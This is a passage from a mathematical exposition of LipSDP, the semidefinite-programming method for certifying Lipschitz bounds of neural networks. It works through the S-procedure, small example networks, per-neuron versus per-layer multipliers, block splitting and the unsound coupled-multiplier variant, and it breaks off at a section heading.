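The argument is an instance of the S-procedure, a standard technique in control theory. Suppose we want to prove that a quadratic expression $p(z)$ is nonnegative at every $z$ where the quadratic expressions $q_1(z),\dots,q_n(z)$ are all nonnegative. It is enough to find nonnegative numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ for which

$$p(z)-\lambda_1q_1(z)-\dots-\lambda_nq_n(z)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } z .$$

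If $p(z)\ge\sum_i\lambda_i q_i(z)$ for every $z$, with all $\lambda_i\ge 0$, then $p$ is nonnegative wherever all the $q_i$ are. For quadratic forms, the inequality holds for every $z$ exactly when the matrix of $p-\sum_i\lambda_i q_i$ is positive semidefinite. In LipSDP, $z$ is the vector $(\Delta_0,\Delta_1)$, each $q_i$ is the constraint on one neuron, and $p$ is $\rho\|\Delta_0\|^2-\|W_1\Delta_1\|^2$. The $\lambda_i$ are the diagonal entries of $T$, and the matrix is $-M(\rho,T)$.

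Such multipliers prove the implication, but a true implication may have none. Suppose two numbers $u$ and $v$ satisfy $u^2\ge v^2$ and $uv\ge0$. Then $uv\ge v^2$, because $uv=|u||v|$ and $|u|\ge|v|$. To prove this by the S-procedure, we would need nonnegative $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with

$$uv-v^2-\lambda_1(u^2-v^2)-\lambda_2\,uv\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } u \text{ and } v .$$

The left-hand side is $-\lambda_1$ at $u=1$, $v=0$, so $\lambda_1$ must be 0. The left-hand side is then $-1$ at $u=0$, $v=1$ for every $\lambda_2$, so no multipliers work even though the implication is true.

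With only one constraint, the S-procedure loses nothing as long as some $z$ satisfies the constraint strictly. Yakubovich was the first to give conditions of this kind. A hidden layer with many neurons has many constraints, so Kuang and colleagues call the step "lossy".

A second reason the matrix inequality is not necessary for the bound to hold is that the neurons' constraints permit some changes that no pair of inputs can produce. If no $T$ satisfies the inequality for a given $\rho$, the true Lipschitz constant may still be below $\sqrt\rho$. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) also note in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that solving for the smallest $\rho$ generally gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, not the constant itself.

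### Finding the smallest certified bound

Every pair $(\rho,T)$ that satisfies the inequality gives a valid bound, so LipSDP minimises over all of them:

$$\text{minimise } \rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\rho,T)\preceq0,\quad T \text{ diagonal with nonnegative entries.}$$

The weights are known numbers here. The unknowns are $\rho$ and the $n$ diagonal entries of $T$, and no entry of $M$ contains a product of two unknowns. We can therefore split $M$ into fixed matrices, each multiplied by at most one unknown:

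$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&W_1^\top W_1\end{pmatrix}+\rho\begin{pmatrix}-I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,w_iw_i^\top&(\alpha+\beta)\,w_ie_i^\top\\(\alpha+\beta)\,e_iw_i^\top&-2\,e_ie_i^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_0$ written as a column, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Up to the sign, lecture slides from an engineering course, Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009), use this form as the definition of an LMI.

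Since the objective $\rho$ is linear as well, the problem is an SDP, and any local minimum is also a global one. In degenerate cases, no $T$ attains the infimum. For instance, if one neuron has zero input weights but feeds into the same output as another, $\rho$ may approach its infimum only as the first neuron's multiplier grows without bound.

The matrix inequality is linear only if the unknown is $\rho$, the square of the bound, and the weights stay fixed. The matrix would contain $L^2$ if the unknown were $L$. A training method that adjusts $W_0$ and $T$ together involves the product $TW_0$ of two unknowns, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) points out that the problem is then no longer convex.

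### The opposing-pair network

A network with two neurons is small enough to solve by hand. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* introduced it as a test case. It has one input, one output, tanh activation functions and

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_0=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=-0.5 .$$

Both neurons respond to the input in the same direction, but their output weights have opposite signs, so we can call it the opposing-pair network. Since $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh t$, the function it computes is

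$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5 ,$$

a single bump that stays within 0.09 of the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2.

For LipSDP, take slopes in $[0,1]$ and give both neurons the same multiplier, $T=tI$. The matrix becomes

$$M(\rho,tI)=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho&-t&-t\\-t&1-2t&-1\\-t&-1&1-2t\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $a$ be the change in the input and $u$ and $v$ the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. At the vector $(a,u,v)$, the quadratic form of this matrix is

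$$-\rho a^2-2ta(u+v)-2t(u^2+v^2)+(u-v)^2 .$$

Because $2(u^2+v^2)=(u+v)^2+(u-v)^2$, we can rearrange it into a sum of squares:

$$-(\rho-t)\,a^2-t\,(a+u+v)^2+(1-t)\,(u-v)^2 .$$

Because the three squares can vary independently, the form is nonpositive everywhere if and only if $t\ge1$ and $\rho\ge t$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is therefore 1, reached at $t=1$. LipSDP certifies a bound of 1 on the Lipschitz constant, half the product bound.

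With $t=\rho=1$, the proof of the theorem reduces to one identity. The output changes by $v-u$, and

$$(v-u)^2=a^2-(a+u+v)^2-q ,$$

where $q\ge0$ is again the value of the neurons' constraint. The squared output change is thus the squared input change minus two nonnegative terms. Between the inputs $-2$ and 0, for example, the output changes by about 1.29. Its square is 1.66, which equals $4-0.06-2.28$.

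Giving the two neurons different multipliers cannot improve the bound. The quadratic constraints allow the first neuron to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0, and the output then changes by as much as the input, so no sound method that uses only these constraints and the weights can give a bound below 1.

The true constant is slightly lower. The derivative of $f$ is

$$f'(x)=\frac{1}{\cosh^2(x+1)}-\frac{1}{\cosh^2(x-1)} ,$$

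and its largest absolute value is about 0.93, at $x\approx\pm1.06$. At $x=-1$ the first neuron has its full slope of 1, but the second still has a slope of about 0.07, which counts against it. This depends on the biases. If they were $-b$ and $b$ with a large $b$, the true constant would be almost 1. If they were equal, the two neurons would cancel completely and the constant would be 0. LipSDP returns 1 in every case.

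The improvement over the product bound comes from the lower end of the slope interval. The two neurons cannot move in opposite directions as the input rises, so their contributions to the output partly cancel. The interval $[-1,1]$ limits only how steep each neuron is, so one slope could be 1 and the other $-1$, and the best certifiable constant would again be 2. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the same effect with $\varphi(\mu x)-\varphi(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. Its Lipschitz constant is $\mu-\lambda$ if $\varphi$ has slope 1 everywhere. The best bound is $\mu$ if the slopes lie in $[0,1]$ and $\mu+\lambda$ if they lie in $[-1,1]$.

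### Several hidden layers

One could apply the theorem to each part of a deeper network and multiply the results, but this would bring back the main weakness of the product bound. LipSDP instead covers the whole network with one inequality. It stacks the input and the outputs of all hidden layers in one long vector $\mathbf{x}=(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_\ell)$ and uses two matrices to select from it. For two hidden layers they are

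$$A=\begin{pmatrix}W_0&0&0\\0&W_1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

In general, $A$ has $W_0,\dots,W_{\ell-1}$ along its diagonal followed by a column of zero blocks, and $B$ has a column of zero blocks followed by an identity matrix. If $b$ stacks the biases of the hidden layers, $A\mathbf{x}+b$ contains the inputs to all neurons and $B\mathbf{x}$ contains their outputs. The equations of all hidden layers then become $B\mathbf{x}=\phi(A\mathbf{x}+b)$.

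Let $n$ now be the total number of hidden neurons, and let $T$ be an $n\times n$ diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries. Theorem 2 of Fazlyab and colleagues uses the matrix

$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,T&(\alpha+\beta)\,T\\(\alpha+\beta)\,T&-2T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&&&\\&0&&\\&&\ddots&\\&&&W_\ell^\top W_\ell\end{pmatrix},$$

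where the blank blocks of the last matrix are zero. If $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$, then $\sqrt\rho$ is again an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With one hidden layer, $A=(W_0\ \ 0)$ and $B=(0\ \ I)$, and the matrix is the same as in Theorem 1.

The proof also carries over. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, let $\Delta=(\Delta_0,\dots,\Delta_\ell)$ be the difference between their stacked vectors. Then $A\Delta$ is the change in the inputs to all neurons, and $B\Delta$ is the change in their outputs. The quadratic form of the first term at $\Delta$ is therefore the constraint on all $n$ neurons together, which is nonnegative. The second term contributes $\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2-\rho\|x-y\|^2$. Since the sum is at most zero, the second term must be too. $M$ is still linear in $\rho$ and $T$ jointly, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is still an SDP.

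### The block-tridiagonal form

Write $T_k$ for the part of $T$ that belongs to the $k$-th hidden layer. For slopes in $[0,1]$, multiplying out the product gives

$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W_0^\top T_1&&\\T_1W_0&-2T_1&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&W_{\ell-1}^\top T_\ell\\&&T_\ell W_{\ell-1}&-2T_\ell+W_\ell^\top W_\ell\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's nonzero blocks all lie on the diagonal or immediately next to it, because each layer receives its input only from the layer before. Several faster algorithms use this structure to eliminate one layer at a time.

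Recent papers often state LipSDP in a slightly different form. In the version used by Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, the unknowns are a number $\gamma$ and diagonal matrices $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_\ell$ with nonnegative entries, and the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}I&-W_0^\top\Lambda_1&&&\\-\Lambda_1W_0&2\Lambda_1&\ddots&&\\&\ddots&\ddots&-W_{\ell-1}^\top\Lambda_\ell&\\&&-\Lambda_\ell W_{\ell-1}&2\Lambda_\ell&-W_\ell^\top\\&&&-W_\ell&\gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

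The certified constant is $\sqrt\gamma$. The matrix in the inequality has an extra block row and column for the output, and the last weight matrix is not squared in it.

A Schur complement shows that the two forms agree. For $\gamma>0$, eliminating the last block, $\gamma I$, changes only the block $2\Lambda_\ell$, because the only nonzero off-diagonal block in the last column is $-W_\ell^\top$. The changed block becomes $2\Lambda_\ell-\tfrac1\gamma W_\ell^\top W_\ell$. Multiplying the remaining matrix by $-\gamma$, which reverses the inequality, and setting $\rho=\gamma$ and $T_k=\gamma\Lambda_k$ gives $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$. Every step is reversible, so both forms certify the same constants. Both are linear in their unknowns, even though the substitution $T_k=\gamma\Lambda_k$ multiplies two unknowns together.

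For the opposing-pair network, the solution $t=\rho=1$ corresponds to $\Lambda_1=I$ and $\gamma=1$. The quadratic form of Syed and Hu's matrix at a vector $(a,u,v,c)$ is then $(a+u+v)^2+(u-v+c)^2$, which is never negative.

Other papers choose the form that suits their purpose. For one hidden layer, *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* and Yin and Lesage-Landry keep the original $\rho$ and $T$ but add a block for the output:

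$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W_0^\top T&0\\TW_0&-2T&W_1^\top\\0&W_1&-I\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Eliminating the block $-I$ gives back the matrix of Theorem 1. With the block kept, the weights appear only linearly when $T$ is fixed, which is convenient for training. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, study networks whose last hidden layer is also the output, so that $W_\ell$ is the identity. They divide the whole inequality by $\rho$ and maximise $1/\rho$. They require the matrix to be strictly negative definite, but this does not change the best bound, because a strictly feasible pair always exists and mixing a little of it into any other feasible pair gives a strictly feasible pair.

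The symbols are easy to confuse, especially since $L$ stands for the Lipschitz bound in some papers and for its square in others.

| Source | Unknowns | In terms of $\rho$ and $T$ | Certified constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | $\rho$, $T$ | unchanged | $\sqrt\rho$ |
| *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* | $L^2$, $T$ | $L^2=\rho$ | $L$ |
| Syed and Hu | $\gamma$, $\Lambda$ | $\gamma=\rho$, $\Lambda=T/\rho$ | $\sqrt\gamma$ |
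| Wang and colleagues | $1/L$, $\Lambda$ | $L=\rho$, $\Lambda=T/\rho$ | $\sqrt L$ |

The tridiagonal form also makes it easy to compare LipSDP with the product bound. Syed and Hu give explicit multipliers for which the inequality certifies exactly the product bound. In terms of $T$, the multiplier for every neuron in layer $k$ is

$$t_k=\|W_k\|^2\,\|W_{k+1}\|^2\cdots\|W_\ell\|^2 ,$$

which is the squared product bound of the part of the network after that layer. Set $\rho=t_0$ and $t_{\ell+1}=1$. Completing the squares then gives

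$$-\Delta^\top M\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}t_k\,\|\Delta_k-W_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}\|^2+\sum_{k=0}^{\ell}\Bigl(t_k\|\Delta_k\|^2-t_{k+1}\|W_k\Delta_k\|^2\Bigr).$$

Each bracket is nonnegative because $t_k=\|W_k\|^2t_{k+1}$, so $M\preceq0$. For slopes in $[0,1]$, the optimal LipSDP bound therefore never exceeds the product bound, even if all neurons in a layer share one multiplier. For the opposing-pair network, this choice of multipliers gives $t=2$ and $\rho=4$, and solving the SDP improves these to $t=1$ and $\rho=1$.

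### Other norms

LipSDP measures input and output changes by their Euclidean length. It can also use weighted lengths $\|x\|_P=\sqrt{x^\top Px}$ with $P\succ0$, which are useful when the inputs have different units. Weighting the input length changes $-\rho I$ to $-\rho P$ in the matrix. Weighting the output length changes $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ to $W_\ell^\top PW_\ell$, where $P$ now has the size of the output. The proof stays the same, and neither change loosens the bound. Wang and colleagues instead weight the input length by changing coordinates. They write $P=R^\top R$, then treat $Rx$ as the input and $W_0R^{-1}$ as the first weight matrix.

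Other norms need a conversion. For $p\ge1$, the $p$-norm of a vector is $\|x\|_p=(|x_1|^p+\dots+|x_n|^p)^{1/p}$, and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The Euclidean length is the case $p=2$. Suppose a network has $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs and a Euclidean bound $L_2$. If we measure input changes in the $q$-norm, with $q\ge2$, and output changes in the $p$-norm, with $p\le2$, then the standard inequalities between norms give

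$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_p\ \le\ n^{\frac12-\frac1q}\,m^{\frac1p-\frac12}\,L_2\,\|x-y\|_q .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues give this formula without restricting $p$ and $q$, but it can fail outside these ranges. For the function $f(x)=x$ with $m$ outputs, the Euclidean norm for the input and the $\infty$-norm for the output, the formula gives a constant of $1/\sqrt m$. The true constant is 1, because changing a single coordinate by 1 is a change of size 1 in both norms. The fix is to replace the factor containing $n$ with 1 if $q<2$, and the factor containing $m$ with 1 if $p>2$. The first version of the paper also used the number of inputs in both factors, which is correct only if the network has as many inputs as outputs.

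The conversion factor is largest for the $\infty$-norm on the input, which describes disturbances that may change every pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount. The factor is then $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel.

How loose the converted bound is depends on the network. For example, two linear functions of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image can both have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 but respond differently when every pixel changes by 0.01. If the function is the sum of all pixels divided by 28, the output changes by 0.28, so the factor of 28 is exact. If the function returns one pixel, the output changes by 0.01, and the converted bound is 28 times too large.

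## One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

The matrix inequality certifies a bound for every diagonal $T$ with nonnegative entries, so the semidefinite program can search all of these matrices or only some of them. Fazlyab and colleagues define two variants. LipSDP-Neuron gives each hidden neuron its own multiplier, and LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all neurons of a hidden layer. If the $k$-th hidden layer has $n_k$ neurons and all hidden layers together have $n$, the two multiplier matrices are

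$$T_{\text{Neuron}}=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n),\qquad T_{\text{Layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}t_1I_{n_1}&&\\&\ddots&\\&&t_\ell I_{n_\ell}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Counting $\rho$, LipSDP-Neuron has $n+1$ unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has $\ell+1$. For hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron has 61 unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has 4. The matrix $M(\rho,T)$ has the same size either way. The first version of the paper also included LipSDP-Network, which added multipliers for pairs of neurons and turned out to be unsound.

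Every $T$ allowed in LipSDP-Layer is also allowed in LipSDP-Neuron, so LipSDP-Neuron's bound is never larger. The bounds can be equal, as in the opposing-pair network, where separate multipliers don't help and both bounds are 1.

### What a multiplier does

Take one hidden layer and slopes in $[0,1]$. For any $\rho$ and $T$ that satisfy the matrix inequality, the proof of the bound comes down to

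$$\rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2-\|W_1\Delta_1\|^2=\lambda_1q_1+\dots+\lambda_nq_n+r ,$$

where $q_i\ge0$ is the quadratic constraint on neuron $i$ and $r=-\Delta^\top M\Delta\ge0$ is a remainder. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets how much of the proof rests on that neuron's inequality. If it is zero, the proof makes no use of what the neuron's activation function does.

A multiplier can be zero only if its neuron has no effect on the output. The diagonal entry of $M$ for neuron $i$ is $\|c_i\|^2-2\lambda_i$, where $c_i$ is the column of $W_1$ that holds the neuron's output weights. A negative semidefinite matrix has no positive diagonal entries, so $\lambda_i$ must be at least $\tfrac12\|c_i\|^2$. Neurons with large output weights therefore require large multipliers, but a multiplier that is too large loosens the bound, as the one-neuron example showed. When output weights vary widely within a layer,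 a shared multiplier large enough for the neuron with the largest weights can be too large for the others.

### The diagonal network

A simple example of this problem is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons, two outputs, no biases and the weights

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This network, which we can call the diagonal network, computes $f(x_1,x_2)=(\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1),\,2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. Each output depends on a different input, with slope 0 or 2, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. Both weight matrices have norm 2, so the product bound is 4.

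Because the weight matrices are diagonal, $M$ splits into a separate two-by-two matrix for each neuron. For a neuron with input weight $a$, output weight $c$ and multiplier $t$, the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho&ta\\ta&c^2-2t\end{pmatrix}\preceq0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\rho\,(2t-c^2)\ge t^2a^2 .$$

For a given multiplier $t$, the smallest possible $\rho$ is $t^2a^2/(2t-c^2)$, which is lowest at $t=c^2$, where it equals $a^2c^2$. The first neuron has $a=2$ and $c=1$, so its best multiplier is 1. The second has $a=1$ and $c=2$, so its best multiplier is 4. With these multipliers, both neurons require $\rho\ge4$, and LipSDP-Neuron returns the exact constant, 2.

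LipSDP-Layer has to find one $t$ for both neurons:

| Shared $t$ | $\rho$ needed for neuron 1 | $\rho$ needed for neuron 2 | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.79 | 10.13 | 3.18 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 4 | 3.02 |

Between $t=2$ and $t=4$, the first neuron's requirement rises and the second's falls. They meet at $t=2.5$, which is the best choice, and LipSDP-Layer returns 2.5.

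The loss arises because a shared multiplier pools the two inequalities, so the proof uses only $q_1+q_2\ge0$, and slack in one inequality can offset a violation of the other. Suppose the input changes by $(2,1)$, which changes the inputs to the neurons by 4 and 1, and suppose both neurons' outputs change by 2.5. This is possible for the first neuron, where $q_1=2\cdot2.5\cdot(4-2.5)=7.5$. The second neuron's output can't change by more than its input, and this violation gives $q_2=2\cdot2.5\cdot(1-2.5)=-7.5$. The sum is 0, so the pooled inequality still holds. The network's output would change by $(2.5,5)$, which is 2.5 times as long as the input change, so a bound proved with a shared multiplier can't be lower than 2.5.

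The gap between the two variants' bounds can be arbitrarily large. With $W_0=\mathrm{diag}(m,1)$, $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(1,m)$ and $m>1$, the same calculation gives $m$ for LipSDP-Neuron, $(m^2+1)/2$ for LipSDP-Layer and $m^2$ for the product bound. For $m=10$, the bounds are 10, 50.5 and 100.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number $s$ and dividing its output weights by $s$ leaves the network's function unchanged. If we double the second neuron's input weight and halve its output weight, the diagonal network becomes $W_0=2I$, $W_1=I$. For these weights, LipSDP-Layer and even the product bound give the exact answer, 2. Unlike those two bounds, the LipSDP-Neuron bound doesn't depend on which weights represent the function, because changing the neuron's multiplier from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/s^2$ exactly compensates for the rescaling. Choosing $s=\sqrt{\lambda}$ for each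 neuron turns all multipliers into 1. The LipSDP-Neuron bound is therefore the best that LipSDP-Layer could achieve after any rescaling of individual neurons.

### LipSDP-Layer and the product bound

For slopes in $[0,1]$, the multipliers $t_k=\|W_k\|^2\cdots\|W_\ell\|^2$ of Syed and Hu certify exactly the product bound. With one hidden layer there is a single multiplier, $t=\|W_1\|^2$. All neurons of a layer have the same multiplier, so LipSDP-Layer can use this choice, and optimising can only lower the bound. Together with the comparison of the two variants, this gives

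$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \le\ \text{LipSDP-Neuron}\ \le\ \text{LipSDP-Layer}\ \le\ \text{product bound}.$$

The last inequality is nearly always strict. With the multipliers just given and nonzero weight matrices, the sum of squares for $-\Delta^\top M\Delta$ can vanish at a nonzero $\Delta$ only if $\Delta_k=W_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}$ at every layer and every matrix stretches its input as much as possible. The norm of the matrix product $W_\ell\cdots W_0$ then equals the product of the norms, and the network would reach the product bound if all its slopes were 1. No sound method that uses only the weights and the slope interval could therefore improve on that bound. In all other cases $-M$ is positive definite, so $\rho$ can be lowered.

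There is also a limit to how much LipSDP-Layer can gain. For one hidden layer and $T=tI$, eliminating the block $-\rho I$ by the Schur complement rule turns the matrix inequality into

$$W_1^\top W_1+\frac{t^2}{\rho}\,W_0W_0^\top\preceq2t\,I .$$

Both terms on the left are positive semidefinite, so each must be at most $2tI$. Hence $\|W_1\|^2\le2t$ and $t\,\|W_0\|^2\le2\rho$. Combining the two gives $\rho\ge\tfrac14\|W_0\|^2\|W_1\|^2$, so LipSDP-Layer never returns less than half the product bound. The opposing-pair network reaches this limit: LipSDP-Layer gives 1 and the product bound is 2. The same argument, applied to neighbouring blocks of the tridiagonal matrix, shows that LipSDP-Layer improves on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer.

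In the idealised case Scaman and Virmaux analysed, the product bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per hidden layer. LipSDP-Layer can reduce the bound by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer, so with four hidden layers its bound is still at least $(\pi/2)^4$, or about 6, times the largest gain any choice of slopes allows. LipSDP-Neuron has no such limit, as the network with $m=10$ shows.

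The ordering does not depend on the interval $[0,1]$. For slopes in $[\alpha,\beta]$ with $|\alpha|\le\beta$ and $\alpha<\beta$, the product bound has an extra factor $\beta$ for each hidden layer. With $\kappa=2\beta/(\beta-\alpha)$, every neuron satisfies

$$\beta^2(\Delta x)^2-(\Delta\varphi)^2=\kappa\,(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\,\Delta x)(\beta\,\Delta x-\Delta\varphi)+(\kappa-1)(\beta\,\Delta x-\Delta\varphi)^2 .$$

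The first term on the right is a positive multiple of the neuron's quadratic constraint, and the second is nonnegative because $\kappa\ge1$. The slope inequality, with the same multiplier for every neuron, therefore implies that no neuron stretches a distance by more than a factor of $\beta$. The product bound uses only this property. The argument also covers GELU and SiLU.

A formula can also give shared multipliers whose bound is tighter than the product bound, without solving an SDP. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, choose the multipliers layer by layer, starting from the first. For one hidden layer their choice is $t=\rho/\|W_0\|^2$, which gives the diagonal network a bound of 3.02, between the 2.5 of LipSDP-Layer and the product bound of 4. Syed and Hu multiply this choice by an adjustable number between 0 and 2. For the diagonal network, setting it to 1.6 gives the optimal 2.5.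 The best value depends on the network. They found that 1.3 gave better bounds than 1 on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but worse bounds on deep networks with random weights.

### Splitting a deep network into blocks

Fazlyab and colleagues suggest cutting a very deep network into blocks of consecutive layers, bounding each block with LipSDP and multiplying the bounds. The blocks share no weights, so separate processors can solve their SDPs at the same time. In one experiment, the researchers cut a random network with 100 hidden layers into blocks of six hidden layers each.

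Splitting is sound for the same reason the product bound is. Suppose the first block ends just before a hidden layer's activation functions and the second begins just after them. If LipSDP certifies Lipschitz bounds of $\sqrt{\rho_1}$ and $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ for the two blocks, and the activation functions have slopes in $[0,1]$, then $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$ is a valid bound for the whole network.

It is never tighter than solving for the whole network at once. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the multiplier matrices of the two blocks, $v$ the change in the inputs to the layer at the cut, and $u$ the change in its outputs. The two certificates and the layer between them give

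$$\begin{aligned}\rho_1\|\Delta_0\|^2-\|v\|^2&\ge q_{T_1},\\ \|v\|^2-\|u\|^2&=2u^\top(v-u)+\|v-u\|^2,\\ \rho_2\|u\|^2-\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2&\ge q_{T_2},\end{aligned}$$

where $q_{T_1}$ and $q_{T_2}$ are the neurons' constraints within the blocks. Multiplying the first two lines by $\rho_2$ and adding all three produces a certificate for the whole network with $\rho=\rho_1\rho_2$. Its multiplier matrix consists of $\rho_2T_1$ for the first block, $\rho_2I$ for the layer at the cut and $T_2$ for the second block. Splitting thus amounts to solving the full problem with some multipliers tied together, and the full SDP is free to choose better ones. This holds for both variants.

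Cutting the diagonal network between $W_0$ and $W_1$ doubles the bound. Each of the two blocks has constant 2, so the product is 4, whereas LipSDP-Neuron gives 2 for the whole network. In general, cutting at every hidden layer gives the product bound, and larger blocks give a bound between that and the full LipSDP bound.

Sulehman and Mu (2024) point out in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that cutting between layers does not help when single layers are very wide, so they also divide convolutional layers, the standard layers of image classifiers, by width. Their method relies partly on the fact that if a function's outputs have Lipschitz constants $L_1,\dots,L_m$, the whole function has a constant of at most $\sqrt{L_1^2+\dots+L_m^2}$. This bound can also lose accuracy. For the diagonal network, whose two outputs each have constant 2, it gives $\sqrt8\approx2.83$.

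### A small example from the published code

The code that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) published with LipSDP includes a network with layer sizes 2, 10, 30, 20 and 2. Its weights are random numbers between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The documentation says that it has four hidden layers, but these sizes make three hidden layers and four weight matrices. "Two-layer" blocks therefore presumably contain two weight matrices each, with the cut at the layer of 30 neurons. The documentation lists these results:

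| Method | Bound | Excess over LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 36.482 | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron, two-layer blocks | 37.668 | 3.3% |
| LipSDP-Layer | 39.839 | 9.2% |

Here splitting loses less accuracy than sharing multipliers. On the diagonal network splitting is less accurate, giving a bound of 4 compared with 2.5 for LipSDP-Layer, so neither shortcut is always more accurate.

The example is an easy one for LipSDP-Neuron because all its weights are positive. For such networks with slopes in $[0,1]$, LipSDP-Neuron returns exactly $\sigma=\|W_\ell\cdots W_0\|$, the gain when every slope is 1. To see this, let $\Delta_0$ be the input change that $W_\ell\cdots W_0$ stretches most. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices, we can take all its entries to be positive. Pass it through the network with all slopes equal to 1, so that $\Delta_k=W_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}$. Then work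 backwards from the output with

$$p_\ell=W_\ell^\top W_\ell\Delta_\ell,\qquad p_k=W_k^\top p_{k+1}\ \text{ for } k=\ell-1,\dots,1 .$$

Each neuron's multiplier is its entry in $p_k$ divided by its entry in $\Delta_k$. The numerator measures how strongly the neuron affects the output, and the denominator measures how strongly the input affects the neuron. Multiplying out shows that $M(\sigma^2,T)\,\Delta=0$. $M$ is symmetric with nonnegative off-diagonal entries, and any such matrix that maps a positive vector to zero is negative semidefinite. The multipliers therefore certify the bound $\sigma$.

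With ReLU activations, the network reaches this gain because large enough positive inputs activate every neuron, whatever the biases. Its true Lipschitz constant is therefore 36.482, up to solver accuracy, and the percentages in the table are the actual errors of the two shortcuts. When weights have mixed signs, setting every slope to 1 may not give the largest gain, so this proof no longer applies.

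## The coupled-multiplier variant and why it was unsound

The first version of the paper by Fazlyab and colleagues included a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which also allowed multipliers for pairs of neurons. They presented it as the most accurate of the three. But the lemma behind it is false, and for some networks the variant returns values far below the true Lipschitz constant.

### The original claim

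LipSDP-Neuron makes no use of the fact that all neurons usually have the same activation function. It would return the same bound if every neuron had a different one, as long as all their slopes stayed in $[\alpha,\beta]$. The original Lemma 1 was an attempt to exploit the shared function. It allowed every multiplier matrix of the form

$$T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_{11},\dots,\lambda_{nn})+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}E_{ij},\qquad E_{ij}=(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,$$

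where none of the weights $\lambda_{ii}$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ is negative. For two neurons this is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_{11}+\lambda_{12}&-\lambda_{12}\\-\lambda_{12}&\lambda_{22}+\lambda_{12}\end{pmatrix}.$$

In general, the set consists of all symmetric matrices with nonpositive off-diagonal entries and nonnegative row sums. Because $T$ covers all hidden neurons, a pair can also join neurons from different layers. With $n$ neurons there are $n(n+1)/2$ multipliers, so a network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons has 1,830, compared with 60 in LipSDP-Neuron.

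According to the original lemma, the incremental quadratic constraint holds for every $T$ in this larger set. The two theorems that certify a Lipschitz bound rely on no other property of the activation functions, so if the lemma were correct, they would also hold for the larger set. Since the set includes all diagonal matrices, minimising over it cannot increase $\rho$. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that LipSDP-Network gives the tightest bound, although they considered it impractical for large networks.

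For slopes in $[0,1]$, the pair $(i,j)$ adds the following term to the quadratic form:

$$2\lambda_{ij}\,(\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j)\bigl((\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j)-(\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j)\bigr).$$

This term can be negative when the activation function is curved, because two neurons whose inputs change by similar amounts can have outputs that change by very different amounts. For example, a tanh neuron responds strongly to a change near zero and hardly at all to the same change far from zero.

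### Where the proof goes wrong

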